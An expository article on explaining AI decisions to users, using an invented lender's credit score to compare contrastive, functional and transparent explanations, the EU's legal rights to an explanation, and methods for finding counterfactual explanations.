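# Contrastive, functional and transparent explanations of AI, and how users understand them

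## What it means to explain an AI system to its users

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of AI research that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. It began in the 1970s with expert systems, which are programs that apply rules written by hand. Interest faded and then returned in the 2010s. By then, models trained on data had begun to influence decisions about loans, job applications and prison sentences, and many had become too complicated for anyone to understand by reading them.

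The maker of an AI system explains it to the system's users. The maker is the person or organisation that builds the system or puts it into use. A user is anyone who works with the output, such as a bank clerk, or is affected by it, such as the clerk's customer. A request for an explanation is ambiguous because the user may want to know why the system gave one result rather than another, what the system is for and how well it does it, or how it works inside. If the maker answers a different question from the one the user meant, the answer can be true and still not help the user.

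### Giving an explanation and achieving understanding

An explanation is what the maker of an AI system gives its users, such as a sentence, a chart or a formula. Understanding is what users grasp from it, and it shows in what they can correctly answer, predict or do. If a lender sent its exact scoring formula to a customer who cannot read algebra, the customer would have a true explanation but not understand it. If the lender instead sent a clear paragraph that described the model wrongly, the customer would understand the paragraph but be misled about the model. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) separates the question of whether evidence supports an explanation from whether people understand it. The research that *Explanation Navigator* (2026) reviews has repeatedly found that users take away something other than the intended meaning.

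In *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Sokol and Flach (2021) define a system as explainable only if the people receiving the explanation come to understand something by reasoning from what the maker discloses and what they already know. They use decision trees, which are flowcharts of simple questions, to show why disclosure alone is not enough. A reader can inspect every branch of a tree of any size, but will not gain understanding this way once the tree is large enough.

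Miller complained that AI researchers were relying on their own intuitions about what makes an explanation good, so in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) he surveyed more than 250 social science publications. He found that people ask why one thing happened instead of another, even when they don't state the alternative. They expect one or two causes rather than a complete list, and they find causes more satisfying than probabilities. They also treat explaining as a conversation, in which the explainer adjusts to what the other person seems to believe. Nearly all of this evidence concerns people explaining everyday events to one another, so Miller's proposal to apply it to AI still needed testing.

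In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez (2019) argues that the field should aim for understanding instead of explanation. Philosophers of science traditionally require an explanation to be true, and he considers explanations in that strict sense out of reach because nobody can trace a particular output of a deep neural network to particular causal paths inside it. Understanding, however, can tolerate some inaccuracy. A subway map distorts distances and the course of the tunnels, and these distortions help passengers understand the network, provided the lines, stations and intersections are right. Páez therefore recommends simplified stand-in models, as long as they are as faithful as possible to the original and their makers are open about where they fail. He adds that the right amount of simplification depends on the audience, since the doctors and parole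 officers who use a model will never become computer scientists.

Páez applies this argument only to models that nobody can read, not to simpler ones. Even for unreadable models, his tolerance of falsehood is risky because users cannot easily tell a helpful simplification from a misleading one.

### One refusal, three explanations

In *Understanding the dilemma of explainable artificial intelligence*, the philosopher Aorigele Bao and his co-author Yi Zeng (2024) distinguish three modes of understanding that XAI techniques rely on. The same division sorts the explanations that makers give. A contrastive explanation answers "why this result and not that one?" A functional explanation describes what a system is for and how well it serves that purpose. A transparent explanation describes how the system works inside, in terms of its data, structure or steps. The paper is a conceptual analysis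 and tests no explanations on users, so it offers no evidence about what people learn from them. Bao and Zeng also raise objections to each kind and propose a structured dialogue between makers and users as the remedy.

An invented lender makes the differences easier to see. Lending is also a field where explanation can be a legal matter: Albini, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations*, cite American equal-opportunity law and the European Union's data protection regulation as sources of such duties. The lender gives every applicant a score:

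score = 0.8 × (percentage of payments made on time) − 6 × (open loans) + 2 × (years of credit history) − 20

The lender approves anyone who scores at least 50. The model's three inputs are called features. One applicant has made 80% of payments on time and has 4 open loans and 5 years of credit history. This applicant scores 30, so the lender rejects the application.

A contrastive explanation might be: "We refused your application instead of approving it because your four open loans took 24 points off your score, which ended 20 points short. With no open loans and everything else the same, you would have scored 54 and we would have approved you." The second sentence is a counterfactual explanation, which names changes to the input that would have changed the output. Páez objects to treating the two sentences as the same kind of explanation because, in philosophy, the answer to "why this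 rather than that?" consists of facts, while a counterfactual is a hypothetical about what would have brought about the other result. Many XAI researchers still classify counterfactuals as contrastive explanations, and the counterfactual is the more useful part for an applicant who wants to know what to change.

A functional explanation of the same refusal would be: "The score is there to pick out applicants who are likely to repay, and we set the bar at 50 because too many past borrowers with lower scores did not." Miller borrows a distinction from the philosopher Daniel Dennett between asking why planets are spherical, which is a question about how physical processes made them so, and asking why ball bearings are spherical, which is a question about what the designer wanted the shape to do. A functional explanation answers the second kind of question. For an AI system, it also needs evidence,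 such as records that support the lender's claim about past borrowers.

The transparent explanation is the formula with the applicant's numbers in it: 64 − 24 + 10 − 20 = 30, where the approval threshold is 50. Anyone who can follow the arithmetic can derive the contrastive explanation from it, along with every other counterfactual. They can't derive the functional explanation, because the formula would look the same if the model predicted repayment badly. The applicant also can't work out the formula from the contrastive explanation, because a lender that rejects anyone with more than one open loan could equally say that having no open loans would have led to approval.

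Bao and Zeng define transparent understanding as more than knowing how a system works internally. It also secures the user's right to know and concerns whether the system will affect the user's well-being. This is a reason a maker might owe users an explanation of the system's inner workings, and it is better kept separate from the explanation itself. An applicant could read the whole formula and learn little about how the refusal will affect the rest of the year.

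### Models people can read and explanations added afterwards

The lender could also choose how much of the model to explain. A local explanation covers one output, as the sentences about the 24 lost points do. A global explanation covers the model's general behaviour, such as the rule that each open loan lowers the score by 6 points. In this model one follows from the other, because a loan lowers every applicant's score by the same amount. Most models in use are not this simple. If a fifth loan lowered the score more for applicants with short histories than for those with long ones, a true statement about one refusal could mislead the next applicant.

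Molnar (2025), in *Methods Overview*, a chapter of a textbook on interpretable machine learning, also distinguishes models that are interpretable by design from post-hoc explanations, which are produced after training. In the design approach, the maker trains only models that people can read, such as a weighted sum or a short decision tree. In the post-hoc approach, the maker trains whatever model performs best and then applies a separate method to explain it. Many of these methods ignore the model's internals and instead summarise how its output changes when the inputs are altered. A post-hoc method is the only practical option for a neural network, where a single output can involve millions of multiplications. However, it adds a layer between the user and the model, and Sokol and Flach warn that this layer can misrepresent the model.

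*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) says that a faithful, well-specified linear regression with meaningful features does not need explaining. The lender's formula would qualify if its weights came from good data. The maker of such a model has nothing to uncover, but its users may still need help. Molnar would reserve the phrase "entirely interpretable" for the very simplest models, if for any, and Páez observes that a fairly simple model stays opaque to people who lack the background to read it. An applicant who has the lender's formula may still not see that closing one loan gains 6 points while waiting two years gains 4.

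### Where the three kinds overlap

Users ask more than one kind of question. Miller's review contains an imaginary conversation between a person and a system that labels pictures of arthropods. The person asks why a picture was labelled "spider" instead of "beetle", and the system answers with a contrast, that spiders have eight legs and beetles have six. When the person asks how it knows that spiders have eight legs, the system gives a transparent explanation by referring to its training data, in which almost every eight-legged animal was labelled "spider". The person then objects that an octopus can have eight legs too, and asks why the system didn't choose "octopus". This question is also contrastive in form, but the right answer is a functional explanation, that the system's function is only to classify arthropods.

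Functional and transparent explanations are especially easy to confuse, partly because "how does this work?" can be a request for either. In *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, Zemla and Corral (2024) asked 329 students to rate how well they understood 41 devices, including staplers, cars and air fryers, on a scale from 1 to 7. Half the students saw pictures of the whole devices, and half saw pictures with the parts exposed. The average rating was 5.37 for whole devices and 4.22 for exposed ones, and 40 of the 41 devices were rated higher when shown whole. In a second experiment without pictures, answering true-or-false questions about mechanisms also lowered ratings, compared with answering questions about function. Zemla and Corral conclude that people partly mistake knowing what a device does, or how to operate it, for knowing how it works inside. The study used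 household objects and self-ratings, so the result does not transfer directly to AI systems. It does suggest that users who receive a good functional explanation of a system may report that they understand its inner workings, even though the explanation didn't cover them.

Páez goes further and would reduce the three kinds to two. Like Bao and Zeng after him, he distinguishes understanding why a model gave a particular output, "objectual" understanding of the model as a system of connected parts, and functional understanding. But he argues that the first is only a local form of the second. Someone who has heard on the news that greenhouse gases cause global warming knows why the earth is warming, but cannot say what a huge volcanic eruption would do to temperatures without some grasp of how the atmosphere works. Similarly, if the refused applicant is told only that having no open loans would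 have meant approval, they cannot tell that an application with 3 loans and 12 years of history would score 50 on the formula and also pass.

That is a good argument about the limits of contrastive explanations, but a weaker one for abandoning them altogether, because the applicant may not need an answer to the volcano question. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023), a manifesto on the field's open problems, reports no consensus on which philosophical account of understanding suits AI, and suggests that functional understanding might be enough for most users in many cases. Páez accepts functional understanding for book and film recommendations but thinks it is too thin for high-stakes uses, because a system that was accurate on past data may fail on new data, and its record of accuracy cannot settle who is to blame for a harmful output.

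Feature importance, one of the most popular forms of explanation in practice, has no settled place in the scheme. It consists of numbers saying how much each feature pushed one output up or down, compared with a baseline. The best-known method, SHAP, takes its rule from game theory, where Shapley values divide a payoff among players according to what each adds to every possible coalition. For a weighted sum the rule reduces to simple arithmetic, as Molnar shows: multiply each feature's weight by the difference between the applicant's value and the average value. Suppose the lender's average applicant has paid 90% on time and has 2 loans and 10 years of history, for a score of 60. Suppose also that another applicant, with 95%, 3 loans and 6 years, scores exactly 50 and just passes. The refused applicant's numbers then depend on the comparison:

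| Feature | Compared with the average applicant | Compared with the applicant who just passes |
|---|---|---|
| Payments on time | −8 | −12 |
| Open loans | −12 | −6 |
| Years of history | −10 | −2 |
| Total difference in score | −30 | −20 |

Open loans matter most in one column and late payments in the other, and both columns are correct. *The Explanation Game* (2019) concludes that the baseline is part of the question, so whoever wants the explanation should choose the baseline deliberately, and the numbers then form a contrastive explanation.

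Feature importance scores don't show which changes would reverse a decision. An applicant who reads "open loans: −12" in an ordinary lender's letter has to guess whether closing one loan would be enough. Albini and colleagues identify three differences between feature importance and counterfactuals. Feature importance divides up the model's score, while a counterfactual concerns only the yes-or-no decision. The importance numbers must add up to the whole difference in score, a requirement that doesn't apply to counterfactuals. Feature importance also ranks the features, whereas a single counterfactual only lists the ones to change. They prove that feature importance can match a count of how often each feature changes across a set of counterfactuals, but only after modifying both methods and restricting the counterfactuals.

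Other divisions apply to all three kinds. *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues, 2023) divides understanding into comprehension, or "knowing that", and enabledness, or "knowing how", each of which can run from shallow to deep. The paper's example is a short program that prints a counting song. A person with shallow comprehension knows that the program repeats some lines while a counter stays above zero; a person with shallow enabledness can make the song start at 77 instead of 99. Someone with deep comprehension notices that the program will print "1 bottles", and someone with deep enabledness can fix it. The two usually grow together, and the paper doubts that anyone gains deep enabledness without comprehending a good deal. This model, too, is a theoretical proposal. Buschmeier and colleagues add that even a good explanation can leave people with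 no understanding, or with a false impression of it.

Their distinction takes into account what the user has to do afterwards, which the three kinds of explanation leave out. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* adopts a similar standard, that people want an "actionable understanding" sufficient for the purpose that made them ask. The applicant who learns that clearing the loans would bring approval can act on it while understanding very little about the model. The clerk who has to defend the refusal needs to know why loans count against an applicant, and an auditor who suspects the model is unfair also needs the formula and the lender's repayment records.

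## Finding out what users need to know

Before choosing an explanation, the maker has to find out who is asking and what they plan to do with the answer. In the lender's case, the person asking may be the applicant, the clerk, an auditor or the programmer who maintains the model.

### Who is asking, and what for

*Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) sorts people who need explanations of AI into four groups by what they know and what they want. Affected persons, such as patients and bank customers, tend to know little about the field or the technology, and they want to understand or contest a decision. Professionals, such as doctors and bankers, know their field well but not the technology, and they use the system's output to make their own decisions. Auditors know something about both and check whether a system is fair, robust and lawful. Developers know the technology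 and want to find and fix faults.

In the lending case, the applicant mostly needs a contrastive explanation, to get approved next time or to show that the refusal was wrong. The clerk needs one too, but also needs a functional explanation of where the score tends to go wrong, to know which applications deserve a second look. An auditor cannot rely on contrastive explanations alone, since an unfair rule may not be visible in any single refusal. The developer can do little without a transparent explanation. These pairings are only a starting point. Dhar and colleagues point out that one person can hold several roles, and that a senior cardiologist and an overworked junior doctor may need different things from the same system.

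The kind of explanation people need can depend more on what they want to do with it than on their job. For *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) interviewed 20 designers and other practitioners who worked on AI products at IBM. (This is Sarah Miller, not the Miller who surveyed the social sciences.) One worked on a tool that predicts late deliveries. Its users needed to know why a delivery would be late, because they could do nothing about bad weather but could fix a smaller problem with a phone call. Users of a system that extracts information from clinic notes wanted to know how it did so, so that they could write notes it could read. Users of a sales tool wanted to know which predictions were likely to be wrong, so that they could concentrate on those. All three groups were professionals using a system's output, but the first needed a contrastive explanation, the second a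 transparent one and the third a functional one.

### The question bank

Liao and colleagues built their interviews around a "question bank", a list of questions that users might ask about an AI system. They started from the available techniques rather than from users, surveying methods for explaining opaque models and working out which questions each method could answer. They borrowed four types of question (how, why, why not and what if) from earlier research on software that responds to its surroundings, and added two more that existing techniques could address. "How to be that" asks what would have to change for the output to be different, and "how to still be this" asks how much could change while the output stayed the same. Three further types, about the training data, the output and the system's performance, bring the total to nine.

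To compare the bank with practice, the researchers then asked the practitioners which questions users raised about their products, and later used cards to go through the bank with them. The interviews yielded 170 user questions, of which 124 belonged to one of the nine types. The researchers set aside 22 of the other 46 that did not apply to AI products in general, such as a request for the summary of an article. They drew five new forms of question from the remaining 24 and added them to the bank.

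Most of the nine types of question need one of the three kinds of explanation. "Why", "why not" and "how to be that" questions need a contrastive explanation. Questions about output and performance need a functional one, and "how" questions and questions about training data need a transparent one.

"What if" questions fit counterfactual explanations badly. If the refused applicant closed two of the four loans, the score would rise from 30 to 42 and the lender would still refuse. That answer is useful but isn't a counterfactual explanation, because the decision stays the same. "How to still be this" is awkward for a similar reason. The lender's average applicant, who scores 60, could take out one more loan and pass with 54, but would fail with 48 after a second. This applicant wants to know the safe range, and the formula gives it more directly than any single contrast.

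Explanations of training data are also hard to classify, because they describe the inside of the system but serve a functional purpose. The practitioners reported that users asked about training data mostly to judge whether the system was good enough to use. They wanted to know about sample size, bias and missing data.

Some questions didn't fit any of the nine types. Some users asked how the system would change over time, what a term meant, or what other people had experienced. Others followed up an explanation by asking why the model used a certain feature at all.

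Here are the questions the refused applicant might put to the lender:

| The applicant asks | Type in the question bank | Kind of explanation | A possible answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why did you refuse me? | Why | Contrastive | Your score was 20 points short, and your four open loans took off 24. |
| My neighbour has four loans too. Why did she pass and not me? | Why not | Contrastive | Someone with four loans can pass with every payment on time and seven years of history. |
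| What would get me approved? | How to be that | Contrastive | Closing all four loans would bring you to 54. |
| What if I close two? | What if | Contrastive or transparent | You would score 42, and we would still refuse. |
| How do you work out the score? | How | Transparent | The formula, with your numbers in it. |
| How often is the score wrong? | Performance | Functional | The repayment record of past borrowers at each score. |
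| Why should open loans count against me? | Follow-up, outside the nine | Functional | Evidence that borrowers with more loans repaid less often. |
| Have you recorded my late payments correctly? | None | None | The lender has to check its records. |

The wording of a question often doesn't show what kind of question it is. "Why did you refuse me?" and "Why should open loans count against me?" both begin with "why", but an applicant who asks the second has understood the contrast and disputes the rule behind it. Repeating that the loans took off 24 points would not help. No explanation of the model will settle the question about late payments, because that question isn't about the model. In this case, even a perfect payment record would have raised the score only to 46.

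### When the answer belongs to a different question

The practitioners often described explanations that did not answer users' questions. Questions about particular decisions came up for every product, and the practitioners often ranked them as the most important. Yet only 37.5% of the products explained individual decisions, while 68.8% described the data or the algorithm.

Where products did explain individual decisions, a common complaint was that the techniques explained "why" but not "why not". Several practitioners worked on text classifiers that highlighted the words that counted towards the result. When a classifier made a strange mistake, the highlighted words did not show why it had missed the right answer. Another practitioner had used LIME, which estimates which features mattered most for one prediction. It could attribute a pair of trousers' predicted poor sales to their boot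 cut, but she wanted to know whether a skinny cut would have done better.

Most techniques for explaining a whole model try to convey its overall logic, but many users only wanted to know the top features or whether the model used a particular one. Users asked how to make the best use of an output more often than they asked for a description of it. Practitioners repeatedly dismissed confidence scores because users could not tell from a percentage whether the system would do what they wanted. They ranked questions about performance near the bottom, particularly for users without an AI background, but thought users should learn about a system's limits, such as whether its makers had chosen to accept false alarms to miss fewer tumours.

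Despite the current enthusiasm for counterfactual explanations, the practitioners mentioned only three user questions of the "what if" and "how to be" types, and did not rank them highly. Liao and colleagues suggest that people may not ask for a kind of explanation they have never seen, and few commercial products offered this one. When prompted, several practitioners could think of uses for it. The choice of products probably matters too, since most supported analysts and other professionals. A rejected loan applicant has a much more obvious reason to ask what would have changed the result.

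This evidence is enough to show that such mismatches happen, but not how often. Liao and colleagues heard about users' questions from practitioners at one company, not from the users. They also counted a question as covered if it belonged to one of the nine types, whether or not the product answered it, so we can infer little from the 124 covered questions about how many users were satisfied.

Liao and colleagues propose using the question bank as a checklist, or as a set of cards that users sort by importance. They also suggest a design process in which a designer finds out which type of question matters most to users, then works with a data scientist to find a suitable technique. The lender would show applicants the cards before deciding what to put in the refusal letter. The researchers intend the question bank only as a prompt for such research and do not consider it complete.

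### Explanation as a design process

Dhar and colleagues also want makers to start with people instead of techniques. They treat explanation as a design process in which makers decide who needs the explanation, what it should cover and how to deliver it. Deciding what to cover includes choosing whether to explain one output or the whole model, and whether to describe the model's behaviour or its internal workings. These choices also depend on the makers' access to the model and how much computing the method needs. Makers can then deliver the explanation through numbers, pictures, text, interactive tools or a mixture. The lender might send the applicant two sentences about the open loans, and give the clerk a screen where changing the number of loans changes the score.

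Each format has its own risks. Numbers can make an uncertain result look objective, and people can read too much into pictures. Dhar and colleagues are especially wary of fluent text in high-stakes cases such as loan refusals, where it can give readers a false sense of understanding and make a decision harder to challenge.

Their worked example is an imaginary hospital with a model that predicts which heart failure patients will be readmitted within 30 days. The "who" is a clinician who has to decide quickly whether to intervene. The "what" is a set of feature importance scores from SHAP, and the "how" is a ranked bar chart. They acknowledge that these choices leave out the patient, the person most affected, and that the chart could hide social inequalities in the data.

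The example also departs from Dhar and colleagues' own guide to methods, which recommends SHAP for developers and auditors, and counterfactuals for professionals such as this clinician. They call the guide a starting point and expect the bar chart to make SHAP accessible. But a clinician deciding whether to intervene wants to know what would lower the patient's actual risk, and a high bar for age gives them nothing to act on. Even a counterfactual would show only what lowers the model's prediction, which may differ from what helps the patient. The three decisions need a step between "who" and "what" in which the maker asks what question that person has, and the question bank could supply it. Neither proposal includes a test of whether users understand more.

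### What European law requires

The law may also limit the maker's choice. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a fully automated decision significantly affects them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22), the Court of Justice of the EU explained what that phrase requires.

A mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as a poor risk. When she asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had reached that result, it told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and it relied on trade secrecy to withhold more. The information she received even suggested that her credit standing was very good. An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought the company should disclose her data,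 the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and a list of other scores to check them against.

The Court of Justice held that she had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough. The company must explain the system however complex it is. The Court added that the Vienna court could find it enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. If a company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the authority or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

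The judgment therefore favours contrastive explanations over raw transparent ones, but not every counterfactual would be enough. The Court also said that people must be able to understand which of their personal data the system used. "With no open loans, we would have approved you" is true of the refused applicant, but it omits that payment record and length of credit history counted too. A safer letter would name all three features and say how changes in them would have affected the result. The lender might argue that its formula is too simple to count as complex, but it would still have to present the formula in a form the applicant could follow. The Court reasoned that people cannot effectively contest a decision if they do not understand the reasons for it.

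Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a second right to an explanation. The current wording, published by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk as *Article 86*, covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". Explaining the system's role is close to a functional explanation, while explaining the main elements of the decision will often call for a contrastive one. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, lists credit scoring as a high-risk use.

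Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. The GDPR right described by the Court concerns decisions based solely on automated processing, so Article 86 will probably matter most when a person makes the final decision, for example when a clerk consults the score before refusing a loan.

It is uncertain whether an applicant could enforce Article 86 against a lender today. The AI Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026. Shortly before that, the European Parliament and Council postponed the main rules for high-risk uses such as credit scoring to 2 December 2027, in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). They did not postpone Article 86, so on a plain reading it has applied since August 2026. But the article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are among those postponed. The amended Act also generally exempts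 systems on the market before the December 2027 date unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The right to an explanation under the GDPR does not depend on either date.

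## How to explain a decision by contrast

To answer "why this result and not that one?", the explainer has to find a difference between the two cases. Many causes of the result can't be used as the answer because both cases share them.

### What the question compares

In *Making a Difference*, the philosopher Peter Lipton argues that a good answer to "why P rather than Q?" cites a cause of P that has no counterpart in the case of Q. Suppose Smith has paresis, a partial paralysis that untreated syphilis can cause, and Jones does not. Smith's syphilis explains why he, rather than Jones, developed paresis if Jones never had syphilis, but it does not explain why Smith developed it rather than Doe if Doe had syphilis too.

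The lender refused an applicant with four open loans but approved a neighbour who also has four. The loans are a cause of the refusal, but they cannot explain why the lender refused the applicant rather than the neighbour. Suppose the neighbour had made every payment on time and had seven years of credit history. Payments account for 16 points of the 20-point gap between their scores, and credit history accounts for the other 4. An earlier proposal by David Lewis would accept the loans as an explanation. Lewis asked for a cause of P (the applicant being refused) that would not have been a cause of Q (the neighbour being refused). The applicant's loans meet this test because they could never have caused the lender to refuse the neighbour.

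The alternative that the questioner has in mind is called the foil, and Miller stresses that the right answer depends on it. "Because she was hot" explains why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it closed, but not why she opened the door rather than turning on the air conditioning. An applicant who asks "why did you refuse me?" may be asking why she wasn't approved, why she was treated differently from her neighbour, or why the same lender said yes last year. If the explainer doesn't know the foil and assumes it is simply "rather than not refusing you", Miller warns, a complete answer has to list every cause. An explainer who knows the foil only has to give the differences between the two cases, which is easier than giving a full explanation. The foil also shows which part of the model the person finds puzzling.

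When the foil is approval of the same application, there is no second applicant to compare. Lipton admits that his account works smoothly only with two actual cases. He also thinks that people who ask about Smith and Jones often want to know only what would have been different about Smith if he had stayed well. Such questions are vague. For example, it is hard to say what would have been different before a race if the winner had lost. Similarly, an approved version of the applicant might have had fewer loans, a longer history or a better payment record. Anyone who writes a counterfactual explanation has to choose between these versions.

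### Finding the nearest different input

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, choose the version that differs least from the real one. Each counterfactual changes some features and leaves all the others as they were. To find the changes, the researchers search for the input x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

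- x is the person's actual data, and x′ is a candidate for the counterfactual.
- f(x′) is the model's output for the candidate. Training adjusts a model's weights to fit the data. Here the weights stay fixed and the search adjusts the data.
- y′ is the wanted output, which for the lender is a score of 50.
- (f(x′) − y′)² is the penalty for missing it. A candidate who scores 45 incurs a penalty of 25. Since 54 is as good as 50 to an applicant, the lender would penalise only shortfalls.
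- d(x, x′) is the distance between the candidate and the actual data.
- λ sets how much a miss counts against distance. If λ is small, the cheapest solution is to leave the data almost unchanged and miss the target, so the search repeats with larger and larger values until the miss is negligible.

This kind of search can get stuck on a candidate that is better than those close to it but not the best overall. Wachter and colleagues therefore run it from several random starting points and keep the best result. The other results can serve as alternative explanations.

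The distance needs a common unit, because a year of history and a percentage point of payments aren't directly comparable. Wachter and colleagues divide each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, and add up the results. To get this figure for credit history, the lender would find the median length of history, work out how far each person is from it, and take the median of those gaps. Suppose the lender's typical spreads are 5 percentage points of payments on time, 1 loan and 4 years of history. One unit of distance then adds 4 points to the score through payments, 6 through loans and 8 through history. These are some of the ways for the refused applicant to get from 30 to at least 50:

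| Change to the applicant's data | Score | Distance | Features changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten more years of history | 50 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Three fewer loans and one more year of history | 50 | 3.25 | 2 |
| Three fewer loans and 82.5% of payments on time | 50 | 3.5 | 2 |
| No open loans | 54 | 4.0 | 1 |
| Two fewer loans and 90% of payments on time | 50 | 4.0 | 2 |

The nearest counterfactual is "With fifteen years of credit history instead of five, we would have approved you." This explanation is true and easy to follow, but it doesn't help someone who needs a loan this year. Wachter and colleagues say that the smallest change is not always the most helpful, and that it matters whether a person can change the feature at all.

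The lender therefore has to decide what counts as changeable. If it holds history at five years, the nearest answer becomes three fewer loans with 82.5% of payments on time. But this is too strict, because everyone's history grows by a year every year, and it rules out the shorter route of closing three loans and waiting one year. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) also warns that a search limited to changeable features may find no counterfactual. This happens to an applicant who cannot pay off any loan and cannot wait, because even a perfect payment record would bring them only to 46. The lender should then say that no change the applicant could make would have been enough.

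### Choices that change the answer

Wachter and colleagues used a small neural network to show how much the distance measure matters. The network predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score, and the researchers asked what would have to change for each student to get an average prediction. At first they added up squared differences without adjusting for spread, and the search returned fractional and negative values for race, which the data recorded as 0 or 1. When they allowed only 0 or 1, it returned absurd grade averages instead, such as 8.4 for a student whose real average was 2.7. Dividing by each feature's spread eliminated the absurd averages. When they then replaced squared differences with absolute ones, the answers changed only exam scores and, for some students, race.

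Squaring has this effect because it penalizes one large change more than several small ones. With squared differences, the lender's search would return about 83.5% of payments on time, 3 loans and 10.6 years of history, so the applicant would have to take in three changes instead of one.

The law school counterfactuals also exposed a bias. For both Black students in the published results, the counterfactual changed the student's race as well as their exam score, which is good evidence that the model's predictions depended on race. But as Wachter and colleagues point out, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is no evidence that race was irrelevant, because it describes only one of the ways to change the output.

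*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) defines *sparsity* as the number of features that change and *proximity* as the total size of the changes. The two can conflict. For the applicant, having no open loans changes fewer features, but having three fewer loans and a slightly better payment record is a smaller change in total. According to the review *Achieving Diversity in Counterfactual Explanations* (2023), researchers broadly agree that both properties are desirable, but they don't agree on what else a counterfactual needs or how to measure it.

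Plausibility is one of the disputed properties of a counterfactual. Searching for the nearest counterfactual is nearly the same as searching for an adversarial example, an image changed so slightly that people barely notice, but that a model classifies as something else. Wachter and colleagues suspect that such images lie just outside the range of real ones. They conclude that a counterfactual must describe a case that is both possible and close, and that their method is not yet reliable for images. Loan data is simpler, but a search could still produce an applicant with 2.97 loans, or a 20-year-old with 15 years of credit history. Developers can restrict the search to regions where real data is common, although *CF-OPT* (2024) reports that the field has not agreed on a definition of plausibility.

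When it is unclear which change would suit a person, an explanation can offer several. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, built a tool called DiCE to do this. *Evaluating counterfactual explanations using Pearl's counterfactual method* (2023) writes out its objective, which adds the average miss to the average distance and subtracts a score for how much the answers differ from one another. Without that score, the lender might send the applicant five suggestions that all amount to waiting about ten years.

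Too many answers also burden the user. Some methods produce tens or hundreds, and *A multi-criteria approach for selecting an explanation from the set of counterfactuals* (2024) criticizes them for leaving the choice to the user. A maker can first discard any answer if another is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. If the lender holds history fixed, this removes "two fewer loans and 90% of payments on time", because having no open loans is just as near and changes only one feature. But an applicant who can afford to pay off exactly two loans has no use for the answers that remain. The answers also depend on the search method. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) reports that even very similar methods return quite different counterfactuals, and that no method is best overall.

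The maker can also give ranges instead of single values. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that return a lower and an upper bound for each feature. The lender could say, "We would approve anyone with at most one open loan, at least 82.5% of payments on time and at least five years of history." This is true only if the weakest combination in the range passes, which it does, with exactly 50. A range shows applicants how much room they have, so they don't need to aim for exactly 82.5%. It also takes more words, and in the paper's experiment the difference between ranges and single values was not statistically significant.

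### From explanation to advice

People who have just been refused naturally read a counterfactual as advice. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, argue that this reading depends on assumptions that often fail.

One assumption is that a person can change one feature without changing the others. Barocas and colleagues imagine a lender that looks at income and length of employment. If a borrower follows advice to earn more by moving to a better-paid job, their length of employment resets to zero and the lender may refuse them again. A borrower who waits for a raise gains on both features, and so needs a smaller increase in income than the lender named. The same problem can arise with the invented lender if it counts credit history from the oldest open account. Suppose that closing all four loans leaves the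 applicant with only a two-year-old credit card. Their history then falls from five years to two, their score is 48 instead of 54, and the lender refuses them again even though they did what the letter said.

In *Algorithmic Recourse*, Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) show that ignoring such links can also make advice too demanding. In their example, a bank approves a loan if salary plus five times savings comes to at least $225,000. The applicant earns $75,000 and has saved $25,000. The counterfactuals that change only one feature are a salary of $100,000 or savings of $30,000. But if people save 30% of what they earn, raising the salary to $85,000 also adds $3,000 to savings, and the two increases together reach the threshold. Karimi and colleagues prove that making the changes in a nearest counterfactual generally leads to the intended result only if the changed features have no effect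 on other features. They propose searching instead for the least demanding set of actions, taking into account how those actions affect other features.

That search requires a causal model of how the features affect one another. Wachter and colleagues knew that they were treating features as independent, and defended this partly on the grounds that accurate causal models are hard to build and harder to explain to the public. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020) accepts that causal knowledge is usually limited, and proposes averaging over many possible causal models. Wachter and colleagues' better defence is that they want counterfactuals to help people check their data for mistakes, and a mistake in one field has no effect on the others. If the four loans belong to someone else with the same name, correcting the record brings the applicant to 54 and changes nothing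 else. Counterfactuals without causal modelling are therefore sound for checking a decision but risky as advice, which is also the position of *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026).

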